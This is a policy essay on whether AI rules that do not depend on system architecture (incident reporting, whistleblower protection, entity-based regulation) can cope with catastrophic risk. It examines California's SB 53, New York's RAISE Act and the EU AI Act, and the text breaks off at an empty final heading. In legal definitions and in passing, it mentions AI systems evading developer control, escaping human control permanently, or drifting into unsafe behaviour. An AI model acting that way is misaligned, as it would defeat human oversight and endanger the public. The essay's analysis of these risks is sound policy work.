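# AI rules that do not depend on how AI systems are built: what they can and cannot do about catastrophic risk

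## How AI is built today and which rules govern it

Over the past few years, governments have begun to pass laws for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They wrote most of these laws with large models in mind, which wealthy companies train with huge amounts of computing power and then release. Some rules depend much less on how a system is built. A duty to report accidents, a right to sue for damage or a ban on punishing employees who speak up could apply to AI systems of almost any design. Supporters propose such rules as a base for all other AI regulation because they expect them to outlast changes in the technology. Judging that proposal requires knowing how developers build AI systems now, how that might change, and what present laws cover.

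### How developers make today's systems

Architecture, in the broad sense that matters for regulation, means how developers build an AI system and how it learns. (Engineers often use the word more narrowly, for the layout of the network alone.) Nearly all of today's leading systems share one architecture. They are built on a neural network, a program made of layers of small processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The network learns from examples instead of having its knowledge written in by hand. It makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Most leading models use a type of network called the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare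 and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

Pre-training is the expensive stage. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next fragment of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

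Later training makes the model useful. Developers show it worked examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something and receives a reward or a penalty. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or from an objective check, such as whether a sum is right. Since 2025, a growing share of progress has come from this later training and from "reasoning", in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers and uses more computing power per question.

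A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. To make an agent, developers wrap software around the model that lets it plan, search the web, run code and operate other programs. The software feeds the results back to the model as new input, so the agent can pursue a task over many steps. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models of different sizes with filters, a chat window and web access. The same model can be fairly harmless in one product and risky in another, depending on the tools it has.

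Companies keep developing a model after they release it. They collect feedback, fine-tune the model further and connect it to databases of recent facts, all without repeating pre-training. Still, the weights normally stay fixed between updates, and the company decides when to update them.

All this gives a regulator several ways to intervene. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and they need data centres that are hard to hide. Usually one company makes the model, and somebody can test the finished version before release. The developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data.

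### What could replace them

A paradigm shift is a change in the leading architecture or training method large enough to break assumptions people made about the old one. AI went through one when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) replaced rules written by programmers for most difficult tasks. An inspector could in principle read those rules, but nobody can read a billion weights in the same way.

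The next shift in how AI is built could be to systems that keep learning after release, changing their own weights as they work. Two copies that were identical at release could then differ within weeks because they had worked with different users on different tasks. Test results from before release would no longer describe the systems in use.

Another possibility is a highly capable system that needs little computing power to train. Distillation partly achieves this by training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used the outputs of its R1 model to fine-tune another model, V3, for a reported $10,000 or so. That figure leaves out V3's pre-training, and distillation still requires a teacher that somebody has already built. A much more efficient way of learning would need neither that pre-training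 nor a teacher. Such a method is possible at least in principle, since a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model takes in. If developers found one, the number of groups able to build a dangerous system could grow from a handful of companies to many thousands, most of them unknown to any regulator.

Some AI systems are groups of small models that each do part of a task. Even if each model is unremarkable, the group may have an ability that none of them has alone. If five organisations each supply one model and a sixth connects them, it is not obvious who the developer is.

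Finally, developers could build agents mainly on reinforcement learning, with little or no pre-training on human text. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself. DeepMind did not give a later program, MuZero, the rules of the game, so it learned to predict what mattered for choosing its next move. Researchers call this kind of internal simulation a world model, and an agent can use it to try out actions before taking them. Developers can filter a language model's training text to keep out dangerous knowledge, but an agent that learns from its own experience may have no text to filter.

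These designs can be combined, and current systems already contain pieces of all of them: regular fine-tuning after release, distilled models, products with several models inside, and heavy use of reinforcement learning. A shift might therefore be gradual, with no clear date when the old assumptions stopped being true.

Researchers disagree about whether the way AI is built will change. Yann LeCun, who for years led AI research at Meta, argues that models built to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence and that world models are the better route. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that an intelligent system must learn from its own experience. The big AI companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, so they are at least betting that computing power will stay important.

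AI systems built on the present design are still improving fast. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and newer models have since far exceeded that figure. They thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. These forecasts of speed do not settle whether the design will change. Companies have little reason to abandon a method that keeps producing gains, but if AI systems speed up AI research, they could also find a successor to their own architecture sooner than people would have.

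### Rules that apply before and after the event

An ex ante rule is one that people must meet before an activity starts. The everyday case is a driving licence: nobody may drive alone until they have passed a test. An ex post rule takes effect after an event, as when a driver who has caused a crash must pay for the damage. (Ex post rules can still change behaviour beforehand, because people who expect to pay for crashes have a reason to avoid them.)

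The distinction matters for a paradigm shift because rules that apply early usually depend on more assumptions about what they regulate. A driving test presupposes a steering wheel and pedals, but the duty to pay for damage would still apply to a car with neither. Some early rules avoid such assumptions, however. For example, a law can require a company to publish a safety plan before it releases a model, regardless of how the model works.

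Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" when deciding when to regulate AI. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### The laws in force or about to be

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has been in force since August 2024. It sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission, the EU's executive, has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan,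 2026) reported.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires companies that train the most capable AI models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. It defines these companies, which it calls frontier developers, by the computing power they use in training, and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes it as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems, and as an alternative to relying on approval in advance or on liability alone.

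New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will administer it. The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that version and follows California's text closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported.

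The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Large developers have been able to register since November 2026. That month, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's official name for all AI. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and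 xAI, but the White House now names SpaceX instead of xAI. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", but its text leaves room for later laws.

On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

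### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

California and New York define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. The full California text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, sets the line at a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or causes property losses above $1 billion. The risk must be foreseeable, and the developer's model must contribute materially to the harm. The model must also do one of the following:

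- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires a "single incident," so it would probably exclude ten thousand separate frauds that together cost a billion dollars, as well as a slow loss of human influence over important decisions.

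Harm is irreversible if society cannot return to its earlier state or correct the mistake. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage to a port would be catastrophic under both state laws but not irreversible, because the port would reopen, the owners could sue and other ports could improve their defences. If an engineered disease spread around the world, or an AI system permanently escaped human control, there might be no chance to recover. Ex post rules depend on that chance, since someone has to be left to investigate, pay compensation and take better precautions.

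### Which rules would survive a shift

California's legislators anticipated part of the problem. They wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who the law covers. But the department can't make those changes itself, and a new design could spread before the legislature can amend the law.

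The second state law, New York's, would also add little protection. It copied California's central definitions nearly word for word, so a design that falls outside one law is likely to fall outside the other. For example, both cover only models "trained on a broad data set", and lawyers could argue for a long time over whether that phrase includes an agent that learned by acting in a simulated world.

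So we need to answer two questions about each rule. If the leading systems no longer looked like today's, would the rule still bind the right people and require something they can actually do? And if so, would that be enough to address catastrophic risk? A duty to report a disaster within a few days, for example, could apply to any architecture and still do nothing to prevent the disaster.

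## What makes a rule independent of architecture

A rule is architecture-agnostic if its coverage, duties, evidence and remedies all still work when the architecture changes. Lawmakers can write an assumption about AI architecture into any of these four, often without noticing.

A rule's coverage is who has to obey it. A law can cover anyone who causes harm, or only companies that have trained a model above a certain size.

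A rule can cover a model, a system (the model plus the software and tools around it) or a whole company. A rule that requires testing "the model" before release is hard to apply to a product made of many small models.

Officials and courts use evidence to decide whether the rule applies and whether someone has broken it. A count of training operations only makes sense if the AI system had a training run with a beginning and an end, whereas a hospital record of an injury can be used as evidence whatever kind of AI system caused it.

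The remedy is what the law provides after a breach. A fine works only if the violator can pay it, and an order to withdraw a model works only if someone controls all the copies.

A rule can pass this test for one kind of shift and fail it for another. Lawmakers would hardly need to change anything if developers replaced the transformer with another neural network trained in the same way, but they would have to rewrite a good deal if developers moved to systems that keep learning after release.

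### California's law under the test

SB 53 looks general at first. Its duties to report serious incidents and publish safety plans have nothing to do with transformers. But they apply only to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", which the law defines as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need almost four months to get there. The $500 million revenue line for the heavier duties counts affiliated companies too. The full text in AGORA produces three classes of developer:

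| Under SB 53 | Never above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | Above 10^26, revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | No | Short version | Full version |
| Report serious incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | No | Yes | Yes |
| State fines for failing to publish or report | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

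Suppose a firm with 40 employees finds a way to train AI systems with much less compute. Using 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53, it builds a system that can give expert help with a biological weapon. The firm has no obligations under SB 53 because it is not a frontier developer. The law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but this doesn't apply to the firm either. Anyone can send a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law defines a "critical safety incident" as one involving a frontier model, and the firm's system doesn't qualify as a frontier model.

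Legislators left this gap knowingly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for members voting on the bill, lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped models below the computing threshold from the bill, raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to issue regulations changing which developers the law covers. The committee also stated the assumption behind the threshold, that progress in AI "owes mostly to 'scaling'", meaning using more resources in training.

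Some of the duties apply to individual models and others to the company. A developer must publish a report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. If a system's weights change every day, its developer could owe a report daily or never, depending on what it wrote in its framework. The cybersecurity and internal governance duties depend much less on what counts as a new model. The whistleblower chapter applies most broadly, protecting staff who report catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the threshold. Companies that have never crossed the threshold are still exempt.

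The evidence that a rule covers a model is a count of operations, which is hard to make. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but it does not mention the computing power that a teacher model uses to produce training data for a student model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting that computing power, and argues that some recommended counting methods would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work, such as discarded branches of development.

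*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that continual learning makes it even harder to count the computing power used in training. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all the computing power it ever uses might count as training. The threshold would then cover a great many systems and do little to identify the dangerous ones. If computing power used after release did not count, the law would miss whatever the model learned during that time.

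SB 53's fines apply to fewer companies than its duty to report serious incidents. A company above the computing threshold with $400 million in revenue must report them, but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue any frontier developer, large or small.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* treats this narrowness as a strength, as long as the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. A law that covered every AI developer would burden thousands of harmless projects and give a few expert officials far too much to oversee. But the yearly review is unlikely to close the gap, because it does not include "foundation model", the term that contains the phrase about broad data sets. It covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and the law tells reviewers to keep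 these aimed at the frontier and, for "large frontier developer", at well-resourced companies.

The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below it case by case because of their capabilities, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. Size alone would therefore not exempt the 40-person firm, but the Commission would have to learn that the firm's model existed before it could designate it.

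Lawmakers could instead make dangerous capabilities the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

### Why lawmakers counted training operations, and what has changed

Caputo (2025) explains that pre-training was an attractive basis for regulation because its cost makes it possible to track and its results are fairly regular. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that relate the resources used in a training run to the resulting performance, so regulators can roughly predict what the next model will be able to do and prepare for it. They can also put the burden on a few large companies instead of on users. These advantages all depend on pre-training remaining the main source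 of progress, and Caputo saw increasing evidence that this period was ending.

Much recent progress has come from later training and from reasoning, but the leading companies still train on an enormous scale, so a threshold based on training compute still covers them. It is much less reliable for other developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think training it almost certainly took fewer operations than the threshold of 10^26. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained any other model above the threshold, but a company that made only models like o1-mini would not.

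Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a wider problem they call "non-model gains", which are improvements in an AI system's capabilities that do not come from a better base model. They identify three sources of these gains.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model answers. One such technique let a version of the Chinese model Qwen with about four billion weights perform about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. Systems gain comes from the software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. Asset gain comes from something the developer lacked when it tested the model, such as a government's classified data. A count of training operations would not capture any of these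 gains.

Goemans and colleagues expect three more sources to matter in future, and these put pressure on different parts of a rule:

- Embodiment means giving a model a physical body with sensors and motors. A false statement on a screen could become a dangerous movement, and the model's developer may have built neither the robot nor the factory where it works. A rule whose object is the model alone would miss much of the risk.
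- Continual learning mainly undermines evidence. A system that was safe in testing could drift into unsafe behaviour, either because a user fed it harmful data or because it lost some of its safety training. Today's models are mostly static partly because of "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning a new task makes a network worse at old ones. If researchers solve that problem, this safeguard of sorts will go with it.
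- Diffusion means the combined effect of many AI systems in wide use. Trading agents from a dozen firms could set off a financial crash although each worked as its maker intended. Coverage and remedy are both difficult here, because no single company caused the harm.

One objection is that the base model still limits what clever software or extra computing power can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models would control most of the danger. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain useful, but reply that more people will be able to reach dangerous results with widely available models as those models improve. That seems right even if small models never overtake the best ones, because a biological weapon would be equally deadly whether the model that helped to design it was the best available or two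 years behind.

Nine of the paper's eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which might gain if regulators moved some responsibility from model developers to the businesses that build on their models. However, the paper would still leave developers with some responsibility, since it recommends continued testing after release and rules for the organisations that provide the models.

### Regulating companies instead of models

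Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI developers rather than particular models, mainly because companies change more slowly. Their sample text would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plan to do so in the current one. They leave open how strict the duties should be, from simple disclosure to inspections like those of nuclear power plants.

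They compare AI companies with banks because the safety of a widely used AI system, like that of a bank account, depends on what the company keeps doing. A failure in one of a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so US law regulates much of finance through the institution. With medicines, nothing the manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory is likely to make that pill more dangerous.

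The approach also avoids the need to decide what counts as a new model. A company could report regularly on whether it had found major new capabilities in anything it was training, storing or running. That duty would make as much sense for a system that learns every day as for one trained once. Company-based duties can also cover risks that have little to do with any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee. SB 53 already takes this approach in part, since several of its duties concern the company, even though a company falls under the law because of a model.

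Regulating companies does better on three parts of the four-part test. A company is a stable object to regulate, regulators can check its accounts to see whether the rule covers it, and there is somebody to fine. Splitting the business into small subsidiaries would do little to help a company avoid the rule, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected firms as one.

Coverage is still a problem. The sample text refers to "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" and to training on "extensive, diverse datasets", so, as with SB 53, it is unclear whether it covers an agent that learned in a simulated world. Lawmakers could easily cut those words, but it would be harder to fix the $1 billion threshold, which is based on the assumption that dangerous systems will be expensive to develop.

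Open-weight models show how much depends on that assumption. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them. When a large company releases such a model, regulation of companies can still require tests and a careful decision before publication. Afterwards, the company cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them on their own machines.

Imagine that several hundred volunteers in twenty countries train a capable model together, publish the weights and disband. Nobody has spent $1 billion. An inspector would have no company to examine and no central record of use, and a court would have nobody to fine and nobody able to withdraw the model. The rule fails on all four parts. Goemans and colleagues name open-weight models and decentralised development among the cases that company-level rules handle poorly, and they see such rules as a foundation, not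 a complete system.

No one produces a leading model this way today, because training one costs far too much. It could become realistic if training became much cheaper, and an architecture-agnostic rule is meant to withstand shifts like that. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that dangerous capabilities might spread to many developers. They think special rules for the largest companies would still be necessary then, but on how to regulate everyone else they write that "we do not have any very good answer". They warn that strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might achieve little without close international cooperation.

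They do favour spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. In a related example from Goemans and colleagues, companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders. Such a rule can still work when nobody knows who built the AI system, because the duty falls on the DNA supplier.

### Surviving, working and being adequate

A rule that legally survives a change in AI architecture may still not work in practice, and one that works may still not be adequate. A rule survives if its wording still applies to the new systems. It works if people can comply with it, officials can find out when they haven't, and enforcement changes what they do. It is adequate if it reduces the danger enough. A rule must meet each of these conditions to meet the next.

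A rule might require anyone who operates an AI system to report, within 15 days, any death the system causes. The rule has no threshold, and its wording would still apply after almost any change in architecture. A hospital could comply without much trouble, but if a death resulted from the interaction of agents from ten companies, all ten might be unaware that they had anything to report. The rule's adequacy would depend on the harm. It could do a lot of good against a faulty diagnostic tool, because other hospitals would learn from the first one's report, but it would do very little against an engineered disease that spread around the world in those 15 days.

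By contrast, a strict licence for training runs above 10^26 operations might be adequate against some dangers today if governments enforced it well, because few companies can carry out such a run and the licence would apply before any harm occurred. But it would stop protecting people from those dangers once somebody could build an equally dangerous system with a hundredth of the computing power.

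Choosing rules because they are architecture-agnostic therefore favours rules that will last, but these may not be the ones that protect people best. The law against murder has survived every change in weapons and works tolerably well. Governments still restrict access to plutonium, because prosecuting someone after a nuclear attack would come too late to save the victims.

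## The argument for a core of architecture-agnostic rules

Supporters of a policy core can accept that some rules written for today's systems would protect people better for now. They can still argue for passing architecture-agnostic rules first, because a government has to act before it knows how the technology will develop. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows which architecture will lead.
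2. Rules about harms, people and companies work under every architecture.
3. These rules cost little if the risk from AI turns out to be low.
4. They produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

If all four claims were true, a government should pass the core rules now and add stricter ones as it learned more. None is quite true as stated, but weaker versions support most of the conclusion.

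### Acting too early or too late

In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and asked a group of experts how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the evidence dilemma, the risk of acting either too early or too late, and proposes rules that produce evidence. Developers would disclose more about their models and report harm after release, and the law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.

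They used the history of the internet to show the danger of waiting. Its first engineers designed it for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) and could not stop it. Within a day it had compromised 5–10% of the machines on the internet. A court convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress had passed two years earlier, but the weaknesses stayed in the network. By the time the internet became a commercial service, it was too late to change its basic design.

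*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies the same reasoning to SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check what the companies claim. The report calls the law a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It recommends that California build up independent testing, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this report and the California one. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who now works at Anthropic, co-led the California report and helped to write the Carnegie one. The Carnegie report therefore develops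 the California report and should not count as independent support for it.

Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a more ambitious version in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the legal research institute LawAI. They want governments to avoid strict regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. Their main reason for starting early is that institutions take years to build. A government that waits until the danger is obvious to hire experts and set up secure testing will probably not be ready in time.

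### Objections to the premises

Nobody can say which architecture will lead in twenty years, but the next three years are much easier to predict because the leading companies are investing so much in the present design. If a catastrophe is most likely to come soon, and from a system like today's, a rule that closely fits today's systems may be more useful than one that would still work in 2045. For example, a licence requirement for large training runs could prevent a disaster in 2028 even if it became obsolete in 2032.

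Short-term forecasts can fail too. Winter and Bullock point out that SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run for R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research. R1 is still a large language model, so undermining the bill's definition did not take a paradigm shift. This is a good reason to have some rules that don't depend on a forecast, though not to rely on them alone.

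The second premise is too broad because it covers "every architecture". Rules about companies fail if a scattered group of volunteers builds the system and disbands. Even when companies build the systems, lawmakers can easily target the wrong companies. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because small firms can build influential models while large firms in other industries may only be experimenting with AI. They recommend that lawmakers provide a way to replace the measure as well as its threshold.

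Rules about harm have a different weakness, which is that they take effect only after the harm is done. The law used against Morris applied to a new kind of program, but only after the machines had gone down. That delay is tolerable when people can repair the damage, but it is the core's most serious problem when they can't. Supporters can still safely claim that rules about harms, people and companies work under more architectures than rules about training runs do.

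Reporting rules can cost companies little. Under one proposed federal rule, Winter and Bullock note, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months. Bommasani and colleagues add that a company pays to report an adverse event only when one happens. But processing the reports can be expensive for the government. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate of billions of dollars over ten years for the US cybersecurity agency to handle mandatory reports of cyber-incidents, although they expect the benefits to be far greater.

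The email example also covers only one part of the core. Liability is not among the measures Winter and Bullock recommend, and it could be expensive because a company that fears huge damages may hold back a useful product. The low-cost premise is strongest for reporting and whistleblower protection, and much weaker for liability and strict outcome-based standards.

The evidence premise depends on people reporting what happened and investigators finding out why. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance is low in other fields even when reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the EU's duty to report has important limits and that serious incidents could go unreported. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) describes another gap in state laws, which require developers to report safety incidents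 but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A regulator could therefore receive many reports without learning what caused the incidents.

A paradigm shift would also make some of the evidence obsolete. After five years of reports about coding agents, officials would know how quickly companies report and which agency should respond, and that knowledge would still be useful for a new design. But the reports would help them much less in predicting how a factory robot that learns on the job might go wrong.

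### Resilience instead of control

Some supporters of the core think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and people to stay in control of important decisions. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk because further research might show the risk is zero.

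Narayanan and Kapoor also reject policy based on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. AI risk has no record of similar cases, like the crash data insurers use to price car insurance, and no precise model, like the rules that let a poker player calculate the odds. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their "no regret" measures include adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems.

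Resilience is a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working, and it can be built by paying people to find security flaws in hospital software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Nonproliferation means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build models or banning open-weight models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that a single breakthrough in cheap training could destabilise a society that relied mainly on nonproliferation. The damage would be worse if the government had neglected other defences.

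That argument applies to any paradigm shift that makes dangerous systems cheap. It is a strong argument against relying on licences alone, but a weaker one against having them at all. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and a few months' delay could give a hospital time to fix its software. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, which needs money and cooperation from many agencies.

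People can support these measures without sharing Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that view but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because strong defences would be even more urgent if AI were not a normal technology. The agreement is limited because Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open model releases, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

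### Choosing a policy without probabilities

Decision theorists speak of deep uncertainty when nobody can assign a particular set of probabilities to the possible futures. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways the usual method of predicting before acting fails under such uncertainty. Either people cannot agree on the forecast and do nothing, or they trust it and their plan fails when events turn out differently. In robust decision-making, analysts start with the policies instead. They test each one against many plausible futures, find out where it fails and look for changes that would help.

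The government can compare the results using minimax regret. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss there minus the lowest loss any available policy would have achieved. This is how much better the government could have done if it had known what was coming. The government finds each policy's largest regret across the futures and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The losses in the table below are invented to show the method, and higher numbers are worse. Regrets are in brackets. "Licensing" means requiring developers to hold a licence for any training run above a set amount of computing power.

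| Policy | Scaling continues | New design at large firms | New design elsewhere, at low cost | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 40 (20) | 45 (0) | 70 (0) | 20 |
| Licensing only | 20 (0) | 60 (15) | 90 (20) | 20 |
| Both | 20 (0) | 45 (0) | 75 (5) | 5 |
| Neither | 70 (50) | 80 (35) | 95 (25) | 50 |

If scaling continues, the lowest possible loss is 20, so a government with only the core, which loses 40, has a regret of 20. Licensing alone has the same maximum regret because it does little once somebody can build dangerous systems cheaply, though it works well while they need huge training runs. Having both is slightly worse than having the core alone in the low-cost future, because officials spend time and money licensing companies that are no longer the main danger, but the maximum regret of having both is only 5.

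A government that considered only the worst possible loss would choose the core alone, since 70 is less than 75. To avoid a small extra loss in the low-cost future, it would give up a large benefit if scaling continued. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), on the economics of climate change, makes the general point that choosing by the worst outcome is often too conservative. With these numbers, having both gives a lower average loss than the core alone unless the low-cost future is more than four times as likely as continued scaling.

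The table supports including the core, but not relying on it alone. Minimax regret can favour strong policies as well as mild ones. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied it to policies tested on 100 versions of a climate model and, as its title indicates, found a case for faster emissions cuts.

A policy can have low regret and still leave large losses, because regret compares it only with the other policies on the list. In the low-cost future, a government with both the core and licensing still loses 75, and its regret is small only because nothing else in the table does much better. Suppose it could also strengthen hospitals, power grids and DNA screening, and that adding these measures would bring the losses to 25, 50 and 45. The maximum regret of the core and licensing alone would then rise from 5 to 30, while the wider package's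 would be 5.

The table also assumes that a government can pass both policies. If passing the core makes a licence harder to pass, the option with the lowest regret may not be available.

### Surviving a change of government

Political change can end a rule long before a new architecture makes it obsolete. The rule that would have required an email every few months, covering the results of companies' safety tests and the security of their model weights, depended on an executive order by President Joe Biden. Winter and Bullock note that the AI companies did not object to the basic idea in the public consultation. Some conservatives, however, disputed the rule's legal basis. Trump revoked the order in his first week back in office, and officials eventually abandoned the rule.

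Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends designing laws the way engineers design aircraft, which can still land when an engine fails. This means putting duties in statutes and giving more than one institution the power to enforce them. Under the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee could go to federal court if the Department of Labor had not decided their complaint within 180 days. A hostile department could still rush out a bad decision, but it could not stall the complaint indefinitely. Asterisk also proposes independent technical advisers for Congress, which closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. But spreading power this way can also slow down a government with good plans.

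State laws offer some protection against changes in Washington, but Congress can override them. A budget bill in June 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a Justice Department task force now targets California's laws, among others. In September 2026 Governor Newsom issued an executive order telling state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks and wider incident reporting, but a later governor can cancel it.

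Making a rule politically durable can also make it harder to adapt to new technology. A statute is hard to repeal, but it is just as hard to amend when a definition goes out of date, as SB 1047's $100 million threshold soon would have. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the law covers, because it can revise a definition faster than a legislature can. But the agency could also narrow the definition after an election. A legislature could reduce this conflict by writing the duties and a minimum coverage into the statute and letting the agency extend the coverage but not reduce it.

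## What counts as a reportable AI incident

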